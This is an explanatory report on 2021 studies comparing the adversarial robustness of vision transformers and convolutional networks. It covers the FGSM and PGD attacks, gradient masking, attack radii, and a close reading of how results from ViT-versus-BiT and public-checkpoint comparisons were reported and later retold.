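# Early 2021 claims that vision transformers are more adversarially robust than convolutional networks

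## The models, the attacks and the question

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into patches and relating them to one another through self-attention, an operation borrowed from language models. Researchers at Google introduced the first one, ViT, in October 2020. For most of the preceding decade, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network, which classifies an image by sliding small filters over it. Many studies have shown that an attacker who knows a convolutional network can compute a change to an image, often too small for a person to see, that makes the network output the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a network is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right label under such attacks.

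In spring 2021 several research groups tested whether vision transformers share the weakness, and their answers conflicted. One group reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, another that they were just as vulnerable, and a third that which type was more robust depended on the attack and the pretraining data. Earlier work on text gave some reason to expect a difference. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that transformers had usually withstood attacks on language models better than older designs did. They add that those attacks replaced words or characters, which is very different from slightly changing every pixel of a photograph.

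### How ViT and ResNet process an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer from language processing to images by changing its input and leaving the rest almost unchanged. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, 14 rows of 14, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of fixed length, the patch's embedding. The network adds a second learned vector to each embedding to encode the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image and ends up carrying the information for the final decision.

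Self-attention then mixes the 197 vectors. From each vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key gives a score for that pair. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, converts the scores into attention weights, and the patch's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key:

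Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Several of these operations ("heads") run in parallel. A small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. ViT-Base (86 million parameters) runs this whole sequence 12 times, and ViT-Large (307 million) runs it 24 times. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. In a name such as ViT-L/16, "L" means Large and 16 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

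*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, the usual convolutional network in the 2021 comparisons. Its basic operation slides a filter, usually 3 by 3, over a grid of values and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. A block of two or three such layers computes a correction F(x) and adds it to the block's input x. This shortcut let He and colleagues train networks of up to 152 layers. The grid shrinks in stages from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7, and the network averages over the last grid and feeds the result to a linear classifier.

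In the early layers of a ResNet, each value depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the network combines information from distant parts of the image only in deeper layers. In ViT, any patch can draw on any other in the first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attended to most of the image that early. The drawback is that ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a convolutional network has them built in.

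### The training data, and what DeiT and BiT change

That price shows up in accuracy on clean images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on the standard ImageNet dataset alone, without strong regularization, ViT came out a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. It overtook them after pretraining on larger collections. Three datasets recur in the robustness studies:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | BiT version pretrained on it |
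|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 1,000 | BiT-S |
| ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | about 21,000 | BiT-M |
| JFT-300M | about 300 million | 18,291 | BiT-L |

The figures come from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019). Both ImageNet collections are public, but JFT-300M is internal to Google. An automatic pipeline labelled JFT-300M, so roughly 20% of its labels are unreliable. After pretraining on one of the larger sets, a model gets a shorter second round of training, called fine-tuning, on ImageNet-1k or a small dataset such as the ten-class CIFAR-10.

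BiT is a ResNet adapted to this regime. Kolesnikov and colleagues replaced its batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using statistics of the current training batch, with two methods that do not depend on the batch. They also made the networks much wider. The largest, R152x4, has 152 layers at four times the usual width and 928 million parameters. The letters S, M and L denote the pretraining data and schedule, not the size of the network, so BiT-M-R50x1 is a small network pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

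DeiT does without the extra data. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the architecture of ViT-Base and changed the training recipe. They trained on ImageNet-1k alone and augmented the data heavily with random distortions, blends of two images and erased rectangles. At a resolution of 384 pixels, DeiT-B reached 83.1% accuracy, against 77.9% for ViT-B/16 trained on the same dataset. The new recipe alone thus raised accuracy by about five points, so a difference between two downloaded models may come from their training rather than their architecture.

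Some DeiT models also have a distillation token, an extra vector whose output is trained to match the label that a teacher network assigns. The default teacher is a convolutional network, so a distilled DeiT has learned partly from the kind of model it is compared with. The smaller DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, is a natural comparison for ResNet-50, which has 25 million.

ViT and BiT both have versions for all three datasets, so *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) could compare the two families on the same data. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in training data as well as architecture.

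### What the attacker may do

Let x be an image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and y its correct label. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves the following problem:

maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε, called the radius, caps the change to each value but not the number of values that change, so the attacker may alter the whole image. This is a bound on the L∞ norm of δ. The attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

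*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why an attack can succeed within a tiny radius. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by one grey level (1/255) can shift the output by about 590m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

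Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It can only overstate robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The choice of test images also matters when comparing papers. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked only images that the model had already classified correctly, so every model started from 100%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used 1,000 validation images, so images the model misclassified even without an attack also lowered the score.

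### FGSM, PGD and their relatives

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full radius in the direction that increases the loss. This takes only one gradient computation, and for a linear two-class model it gives the best possible attack. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the best direction at x may be a poor one a full radius away.

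Projected gradient descent, PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the reference attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is a small step, and Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, for instance, took eight steps of one eighth of a grey level inside a radius of one grey level. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small images, namely handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

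*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A transfer attack computes a perturbation on a source model and tries it on a target model, whose weights the attacker doesn't need to know. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has been a standard test since 2020.

### Gradient masking

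All of these gradient attacks depend on the gradient showing how to change an input so that the model misclassifies it. When it doesn't, a model can appear robust when it isn't, a problem known as gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on this effect. Using attacks designed to get around it, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

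A classifier with a single pixel illustrates the mechanism. It outputs class A when the pixel value x is above 0.5 and class B otherwise, and its score for A minus its score for B is 100 × (x − 0.5). For an image of class A with x = 0.52, the score difference is 2, the probability of A is 0.88, and the gradient of the loss is about −12. FGSM with a radius of 0.031 lowers the pixel value to 0.489, so the classifier outputs B.

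Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the boundary at 0.5 and every image's label unchanged, and the same change of 0.031 would still fool the classifier. But the score difference is now 200, and the probability of B is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD started from the same point changes the pixel. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would wrongly report that the model is robust.

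The same thing happens in real networks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 model. The gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

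Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of masking: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradient outperform white-box attacks, or the success rate fails to rise with the radius and never reaches 100%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a related test, that a stronger attack should not greatly reduce a truly robust model's accuracy. These tests are also relevant to undefended transformers, since masking can arise unintentionally.

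### How large the perturbations are

Some papers give the radius on the 0 to 1 scale and others in grey levels, the 256 steps (0 to 255) that an ordinary image file uses to store each colour value. The last column of the table shows the range within which an attack can change a stored value of 128.

| Radius as written | On the 0 to 1 scale | In grey levels | A value of 128 may become |
|---|---|---|---|
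| 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0.25 | 127.7 to 128.3 |
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 1 | 127 to 129 |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 | 124 to 132 |
| 0.031 | 0.031 | about 8 | about 120 to 136 |
| 0.062 | 0.062 | about 16 | about 112 to 144 |

The largest radius, 0.062, is 62 times the smallest, 0.001. Mahmood and colleagues used 0.062 for ImageNet and 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues used 1/255. Saving an image attacked at 0.001 as an ordinary file rounds every value back to the original, which erases the attack. Carlini and Wagner pointed out this rounding problem in 2016 and made sure that their own adversarial examples survived it. They also fooled an undefended convolutional ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

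### Adversarial robustness and other kinds

Several of the 2021 papers also measure robustness without an attacker. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of familiar objects. ImageNet-A is a set of unmodified photographs that its makers selected with the help of a ResNet-50. These photographs are called "natural adversarial examples", which can be confusing because nobody computes a perturbation for them.

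Good results on such tests are weak evidence of how a model handles the worst case inside a small radius. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on images with random noise and then attacked it with FGSM. It misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images attacked during training, reduced the error to 17.9%.

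### What "inherently more robust" means

Nearly all the networks in the 2021 comparisons are standardly trained, meaning that they were trained on clean images with no defence built in. Anyone who says that transformers are inherently more robust is therefore claiming that an architecture based on self-attention over patches is harder to fool than one based on convolutions, even when neither has a defence. For comparison, an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it.

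A proper test of the claim varies only the architecture, but researchers disagreed about how to do this. Shao and colleagues used public checkpoints, each tuned by its own designers, because they thought a common training recipe could favour some models over others. Bai and colleagues trained all their models in the same way. Public checkpoints show how the models people download behave. A common recipe is the cleaner test of a claim about architecture, though it can still mislead if it suits one of the designs badly.

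The main comparisons appeared in this order:

- March 2021: Bhojanapalli and colleagues, at Google Research, on ViT and BiT with three pretraining datasets.
- March 2021: Shao and colleagues, on public checkpoints of vision transformers, convolutional networks and hybrids of the two. A revised version followed in 2022.
- April 2021: Mahmood and colleagues, on ViT, BiT and ordinary ResNets under six white-box attacks, with a study of transfer between them.
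- June 2021: Aldahdooh and colleagues, on vision transformers and convolutional networks, including defences that preprocess the image.
- November 2021: Bai and colleagues, on transformers and convolutional networks trained with a common recipe.

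## ViT against BiT at one grey level, with three pretraining datasets

The earliest of these comparisons, from March 2021, held the pretraining data fixed and changed the architecture. Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained ViT and BiT weights for each of the three pretraining datasets from the models' designers. Every model was last trained on ImageNet-1k.

The models in each comparison therefore share the same data but were trained differently. Paul and Chen (2021) compared the same two families in May, in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*. They point out that ViT's designers used the Adam optimizer and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, while BiT's designers used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no dropout.

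The paired models also differ in size. Bhojanapalli and colleagues paired four ViTs with four BiT networks, which they call ResNets. In one pair the ViT has 86 million parameters and the ResNet 45 million. In the other three the ResNet is larger, with up to 965 million parameters against the ViT's 307 million. Differences in computation can be even greater. Paul and Chen count about 4.4 billion operations per image for ViT-B/32 and about 37 billion for its partner, ResNet-50x3. ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 are the closest in computation, at 62 and 71 billion.

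### An attack that can barely reach its own limit

Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized their 1,000 test images to each network's input size, which was 384 by 384 pixels for most. The attack radius was one grey level. FGSM took one step and PGD took eight.

Those eight steps, each of one eighth of a grey level, add up to exactly the radius, which makes the attack weaker than it needs to be. A pixel value reaches the limit only if all eight steps go the same way. If the first step goes up and the other seven go down, the value ends only three quarters of a grey level below its starting point. PGD should improve on FGSM at pixels whose gradient changes sign during the attack, but this version can't move those pixels by the full radius.

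Other researchers usually use a longer path. For example, the 2020 paper *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* uses a step of 2.5ε/K for an attack of K steps, so the whole path is two and a half times the radius. With eight steps and a radius of one grey level, each step would be about 0.31 grey levels, and a pixel value that moved in the wrong direction twice could still reach the opposite limit.

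*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) includes an example of how much the step size can matter. One defence for CIFAR-10 was a group of small ResNets trained to disagree with one another. Its designers tested it with ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, and reported 48% accuracy at a radius of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut that to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. The 2021 models had no defence, so their accuracy may not drop by the same amount, but the example is a good reason to treat the PGD scores below as upper limits on robustness.

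*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that an iterative attack beats a one-step attack and that its success levels off as the number of steps grows. PGD passed the first check, beating FGSM on every model in the Google study. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report only one number of steps, so the second check remains open. If eight short steps fall further short of the worst case on one architecture than on the other, the comparison between them is inaccurate.

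### The white-box results

Each cell in the last three columns gives ViT's accuracy first and the ResNet's second, in percent. Parameter counts are in millions.

| Pretraining | ViT | ResNet | Clean | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | B/16 (86) | 101x1 (45) | 77.8 / 77.4 | 14.3 / 2.0 | 30.6 / 14.7 |
| ImageNet-1k | B/32 (86) | 50x3 (207) | 73.0 / 80.6 | 17.2 / 4.8 | 31.5 / 22.1 |
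| ImageNet-1k | L/16 (307) | 101x3 (401) | 75.4 / 80.2 | 13.0 / 7.3 | 27.8 / 23.6 |
| ImageNet-1k | L/32 (307) | 152x4 (965) | 71.5 / 80.0 | 16.0 / 10.5 | 26.3 / 33.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | B/16 (86) | 101x1 (45) | 83.4 / 82.1 | 10.3 / 10.5 | 31.3 / 33.5 |
| ImageNet-21k | B/32 (86) | 50x3 (207) | 81.1 / 84.4 | 15.9 / 13.0 | 36.7 / 42.2 |
| ImageNet-21k | L/16 (307) | 101x3 (401) | 85.3 / 85.8 | 16.2 / 14.4 | 40.5 / 44.4 |
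| ImageNet-21k | L/32 (307) | 152x4 (965) | 81.9 / 84.6 | 24.7 / 13.9 | 41.6 / 47.2 |
| JFT-300M | B/16 (86) | 101x1 (45) | 85.6 / 82.2 | 5.4 / 8.1 | 22.9 / 30.6 |
| JFT-300M | B/32 (86) | 50x3 (207) | 81.2 / 83.9 | 9.5 / 13.4 | 25.7 / 40.0 |
| JFT-300M | L/16 (307) | 101x3 (401) | 86.4 / 86.1 | 19.7 / 19.5 | 43.2 / 48.8 |
| JFT-300M | L/32 (307) | 152x4 (965) | 86.7 / 86.1 | 17.6 / 17.9 | 40.9 / 52.7 |

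PGD sharply reduced the accuracy of both families. Changing each pixel value by one grey level, which nobody would notice in a photograph, left the best model with 24.7% accuracy and the worst with 2.0%. Because the test used only 1,000 images, two such scores can differ by two or three points by chance, so several of the PGD comparisons don't show which model is more robust.

ViT's lead under PGD is clearest among the models trained on ImageNet-1k alone, where it is ahead in all four pairs by 5.5 to 12.4 points. Size doesn't explain the lead. ViT-B/16 has nearly twice as many parameters as its BiT counterpart, but ViT-B/32 leads by the same margin with fewer than half as many as its counterpart. In three of the four pairs ViT also starts from a lower clean accuracy, so the raw scores somewhat understate how much of its accuracy it keeps under attack.

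After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, three of the four ViT-ResNet pairs are roughly tied. In the fourth, ViT-L/32 keeps 24.7% accuracy, against 13.9% for a ResNet with three times as many parameters. After pretraining on JFT-300M, the two Large ViTs tie with their paired ResNets, and the two Base ViTs trail theirs by 2.7 and 3.9 points.

Under FGSM, ViT does better in three of the four pairs pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but the ResNets do better in all eight pairs with larger pretraining sets, by up to 14.3 points. An evaluator who ran only FGSM on the JFT-300M models would have concluded that convolutional networks are more robust.

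In their closing summary, Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that the two kinds of model are "equally vulnerable" to PGD. That fairly describes the JFT-300M rows and most of the ImageNet-21k rows, but not the ImageNet-1k rows, where they note the transformers' lead but don't explain it. The lead could come from the architecture, from the recipe used for the ImageNet-1k checkpoints, or from an attack that fell some way short of the worst case. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only one checkpoint per model and one PGD setting.

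### Whether pretraining made the models more robust

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also say that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. Their PGD scores support this for ResNets but only partly for ViTs.

All four ResNets score higher when pretrained on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-1k, by 6.1 to 12.2 points. Most of the gain usually comes with ImageNet-21k, and the smallest ResNet, ResNet-101x1, drops from 10.5% with ImageNet-21k to 8.1% with JFT-300M. ViT-L/16 improves with each larger dataset, from 13.0% to 16.2% to 19.7%. ViT-L/32 rises from 16.0% with ImageNet-1k to 24.7% with ImageNet-21k, then falls to 17.6% with JFT-300M.

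Both Base ViTs instead become less accurate under attack as the pretraining dataset grows. ViT-B/16 drops from 14.3% to 10.3% to 5.4%, and ViT-B/32 from 17.2% to 15.9% to 9.5%. Over the same range, ViT-B/16's accuracy on clean images rises from 77.8% to 85.6%. Under attack, the ImageNet-1k version therefore still classifies correctly 18% of the images it originally got right, and the JFT-300M version about 6%. Under FGSM, both Base models are also less accurate with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-1k.

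ViT's early lead therefore disappeared because the ResNets became more robust with the extra data and the smaller ViTs became less robust. The remark that larger models were "more robust" also depends on the architecture and the pretraining data. It holds for the ResNets trained on ImageNet-1k, where PGD accuracy rises from 2.0% to 10.5% with size. Among ViTs trained on the same data, the Large models did slightly worse than the Base models with the same patch size. On JFT-300M the Large ViTs did far better than the Base ones, though Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw diminishing returns under PGD beyond about 300 million parameters.

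Shao and colleagues, whose study this report covers next, used different checkpoints and doubted that pretraining was the source of transformers' robustness.

### Why FGSM works better on ViT

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the difference between FGSM and PGD comes from ViT's first layer, a large matrix that turns each patch into its embedding. The gradient passes through that matrix on its way back to the pixels, so the values across the whole patch change in a coordinated pattern, and one step is enough to produce a fairly effective perturbation. A ResNet begins with small overlapping filters, and its gradient has less large-scale structure. PGD repeats the gradient computation, which lets the attacker build up a good pattern against either network and removes the difference.

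The paper's pictures of the perturbations fit this account. Those computed for ViT show edges along the patch boundaries, while those for ResNets look spatially incoherent. The patterns differ so much that a perturbation computed on one family rarely fooled the other.

If the patch matrix is what helps FGSM, then FGSM should come closer to PGD on a ViT with larger patches. In the results table, it does in all six comparisons between 32-pixel and 16-pixel versions of the same ViT, although in three of them the difference is 1.3 points or less. This supports the explanation only weakly. A direct test would replace the patch layer with small convolutions and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Bhojanapalli and colleagues didn't run one, and they present the explanation only as likely.

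### Corruptions and unusual images

On tests without an attacker, extra data had nearly the opposite effect. For the best-matched pair, the table shows ViT-L/16's accuracy minus ResNet-101x3's, in percentage points.

| Test | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | +5.7 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| FGSM | +4.2 | −3.9 | −5.6 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | −4.1 | +7.0 | +6.9 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | −6.6 | +4.7 | +2.6 |
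| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | −2.4 | +3.2 | +3.8 |

With pretraining on ImageNet-1k alone, this ViT does better than its BiT counterpart under both attacks, FGSM and PGD, but worse on the other three tests. With JFT-300M, it does better on those three tests, ties under PGD and does worse under FGSM. Which architecture is more robust here depends on both the pretraining dataset and the test.

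The results differ by patch size here as well. ViT-B/16 also beats the ResNet it is paired with on all three tests after pretraining on either larger dataset. The ViTs with 32-pixel patches mostly trail their paired ResNets, even after pretraining on JFT-300M. On ImageNet-A, for example, ViT-L/32 then scores 22.8% and ResNet-152x4 scores 51.2%. These are also the pairs in which the ResNet is much larger, so the effects of patch size and model size are hard to separate. ViT-Huge, with 632 million parameters, beats ResNet-152x4 on all three tests after pretraining on JFT-300M, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues left it out of the attacks because it takes images of a different size.

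They also ran an attack that rotates and shifts the image instead of altering individual pixel values. For each image they tried 2,511 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 16 pixels), and counted the attack as successful if any combination produced a wrong label. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches were less robust.

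### Paul and Chen's comparison

Paul and Chen concluded that ViTs are inherently more robust, but most of their evidence concerns the kinds of robustness in the lower half of that table. They compared ViT and BiT, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on six datasets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and three others that test small successive changes to an image, objects from unknown classes, and misleading backgrounds. On ImageNet-C, ViT-L/16 had a corruption error of 45.5 and BiT's R101x3 had 58.3, on a scale where AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scores 100.

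Paul and Chen found that pretraining a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k, rather than training it on ImageNet-1k, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 8.6% to 21.7%. In the Google study, however, the same change of data lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy under PGD attack by four points.

Paul and Chen's most quoted figure is that ViT-L/16 reaches 28.1% on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the accuracy of BiT's R101x3. But the differences listed in their appendix imply 10.4% for R101x3, which makes the ratio 2.7. A ratio of about 4.3 fits R101x1, which has 45 million parameters to ViT-L/16's 305 million. Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google also measured 28.1% for ViT-L/16 but got 25.0% for R101x3, which reduces ViT's advantage to about three points. Since the two papers agree so closely on ViT, the difference in their R101x3 results probably comes from how each group prepared the images or ran the BiT models.

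Two of Paul and Chen's experiments involve adversarial perturbations. In one, they computed small perturbations for 1,000 images with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and then broke the perturbations down by spatial frequency. ViT's perturbations spread over almost the whole range of frequencies, while those of BiT and ResNet-50 were more concentrated. These patterns provide little evidence about how often an attack succeeds.

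In the other experiment, they ran PGD on 100 images that ViT-L/16 and BiT's R101x3 both classified correctly. The radius was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a quarter of a grey level. The loss rose more slowly for ViT, which they took to mean that its loss is smoother around each image. But they don't report robust accuracy for this experiment, and how fast the loss rises also depends on how confident a model is initially. For the same pair of architectures with the same pretraining data, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found PGD accuracies of 16.2% for ViT and 14.4% for BiT at one grey level, so any extra smoothness gave ViT little advantage at four times the radius.

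### How later papers retold the result

According to the Google paper's abstract, ViTs with enough pretraining data are "at least as robust" as comparable ResNets on a broad range of perturbations. This claim allows for a tie, depends on the amount of pretraining data, and covers corruptions and renditions as well as attacks. Later papers dropped these qualifications one by one.

Paul and Chen describe the study as one of "improved robustness" of ViTs over ResNets, and they list adversarial examples first among its topics. A month later, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that ViTs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as convolutional networks are, but "more robust than CNNs with comparable capacity" given enough training data. They kept the condition about data but changed "at least as robust" to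 "more robust", in a sentence about adversarial examples. For PGD and FGSM, the condition gets the effect of data backwards, because ViT's clearest lead was in the models pretrained on the least data.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduces an attack aimed at self-attention, also drops the condition in its introduction. It cites the Google study, along with Aldahdooh and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, for the finding that ViTs are more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks of comparable complexity. This is the "common belief" that Fu and colleagues set out to challenge. The related-work section uses the original, weaker wording, "at least as robust", and mentions the pretraining data.

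The 2023 survey *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* groups the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues with that of Shao and colleagues as work showing transformers to be more robust. It then cites Bai and colleagues as having questioned both for unfair comparisons. The criticism has some basis, since the Google pairs differ in size and training recipe. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues had already reported that transformers had no advantage on PGD with large pretraining sets.

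The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that "later studies" found ViTs often cope better than convolutional networks with natural corruptions but are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In March 2021, the Google group had already written nearly the same thing about models with large pretraining sets.

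## The study that found transformers more robust

Within days of the Google paper, Shao and colleagues posted a preprint, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* (2021), with the opposing conclusion that ViTs "possess better adversarial robustness" than convolutional networks under both white-box and transfer attacks. Unlike Bhojanapalli and colleagues, they attach no condition about pretraining data. The 2022 revision, with "Vision" in place of "Visual" in its title, uses the phrase "intrinsic robustness" in its conclusion. That phrase makes it a claim about the architecture, which is harder to establish than a claim about a set of downloaded models.

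### What the claim covered in March 2021

Some of the evidence in the 2022 version didn't exist when the claim first appeared. The revision compares ViTs with MLP-Mixer, a May 2021 network without convolutions or self-attention, and with ConvNeXt, a January 2022 convolutional network that uses several design choices from transformers. The certified comparison was also added later; the first abstract covers only white-box and transfer attacks.

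Aldahdooh and colleagues summarized the early version in June 2021, which helps to date its other claims. By then, Shao and colleagues had already reported that:

- ViTs withstand PGD and Auto-PGD, the version with a self-adjusting step size that AutoAttack includes, better than convolutional networks do;
- adding convolutional layers to a ViT, or "tokens-to-token" modules that merge neighbouring patches step by step, makes it less robust;
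- the transformer architecture, more than pretraining, accounts for the advantage.

The early version also included a short test of adversarial training.

The wording of the explanation changed between versions, from "low-level" features to "high-frequency" ones. Shao and colleagues argue that convolutional networks rely more than ViTs on fine, rapidly varying patterns that happen to correlate with the labels, so perturbations made of such patterns fool them more easily. When the researchers filtered the perturbations by spatial frequency, ViTs were less sensitive than convolutional networks to the high-frequency ones.

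### Forty steps of PGD at four radii

Shao and colleagues downloaded public checkpoints and attacked them on 1,000 ImageNet images. They ran 40 steps of PGD at radii of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01, which are about 0.26, 0.77, 1.3 and 2.6 grey levels. The Google study used a single radius of one grey level, which falls between the second and third of these.

Rulin Shao's code repository, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformer*, runs PGD by default through Foolbox, a library of attacks. Foolbox's defaults are 40 steps of one thirtieth of the radius, from a random starting point. If the group kept that step size, the path was a third longer than the radius, while the Google group's path was as long as the radius. The longer path was still too short to cross from one limit to the other, so with a random start, about a third of the pixel values would begin too far from a given limit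 to reach it. The robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds here too. Shao and colleagues also checked whether PGD had stopped too early, and ran AutoAttack on the same models.

The transformers' lead is widest at the smallest radius. The table compares one ViT with three convolutional networks there.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 49 | 55.4% |
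| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 42.4% |
| SEResNet50 | 28 | 35.4% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 25 | 28.2% |

ResNet50-32x4d is better known as ResNeXt-50, a ResNet whose blocks split their filters into 32 groups. SEResNet50 is a ResNet-50 with extra units that strengthen or weaken each channel depending on the image.

The 27-point difference between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d is far too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000 images. Clean accuracy doesn't explain it either. ViT-S/16 starts from 77.6%, so it keeps about 71% of the images it originally got right. Aldahdooh and colleagues give ResNet50-32x4d a clean accuracy of 79.7%, which would mean it keeps only about 35%.

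At a radius of 0.01, every model's accuracy is near zero. The advantage exists only for perturbations of a few grey levels or less, and the main figures come from a radius so small that saving the image as an ordinary file would erase the attack. A small radius is reasonable for comparing undefended models, because a test in which they all score zero can't separate them, but the results are little evidence of protection. A ViT that loses 22 points of accuracy at a quarter of a grey level, and nearly all of it at two and a half, isn't robust in the sense used for adversarially trained models.

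Shao and colleagues write in the 2022 text that convolutional networks reach at most 30.0%, but in their own results SEResNet50 and ConvNeXt-S score higher. ConvNeXt-S is almost exactly the size of ViT-S/16 and closes about half of the gap between ResNet50-32x4d and the transformer. It has no self-attention, so self-attention can't be responsible for that half. Its designers gave it patch-like input, larger filters and the normalization used in transformers, and trained it with a recipe close to DeiT's. Shao and colleagues conclude that borrowing from transformers makes convolutional networks more robust, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the architecture and how much from the training recipe.

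### The pairings

The models in the PGD comparison vary widely in size, age and training. The transformers are ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, with 49, 87 and 304 million parameters, and DeiT-S, with 22 million. The convolutional networks are ResNet-18, with about 12 million parameters, two ResNet-50 variants, with about 25 million, and VGG16, a 2014 design with 138 million. VGG16 classifies only 71.6% of clean images correctly, according to Aldahdooh and colleagues, so a modern ViT that beats it is beating a weaker classifier.

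ViT-S/16 has twice as many parameters as ResNet50-32x4d. It has only 8 layers, but they are about as wide as those of ViT-B. The "small" ViT of later papers is a different model, the same size as DeiT-S.

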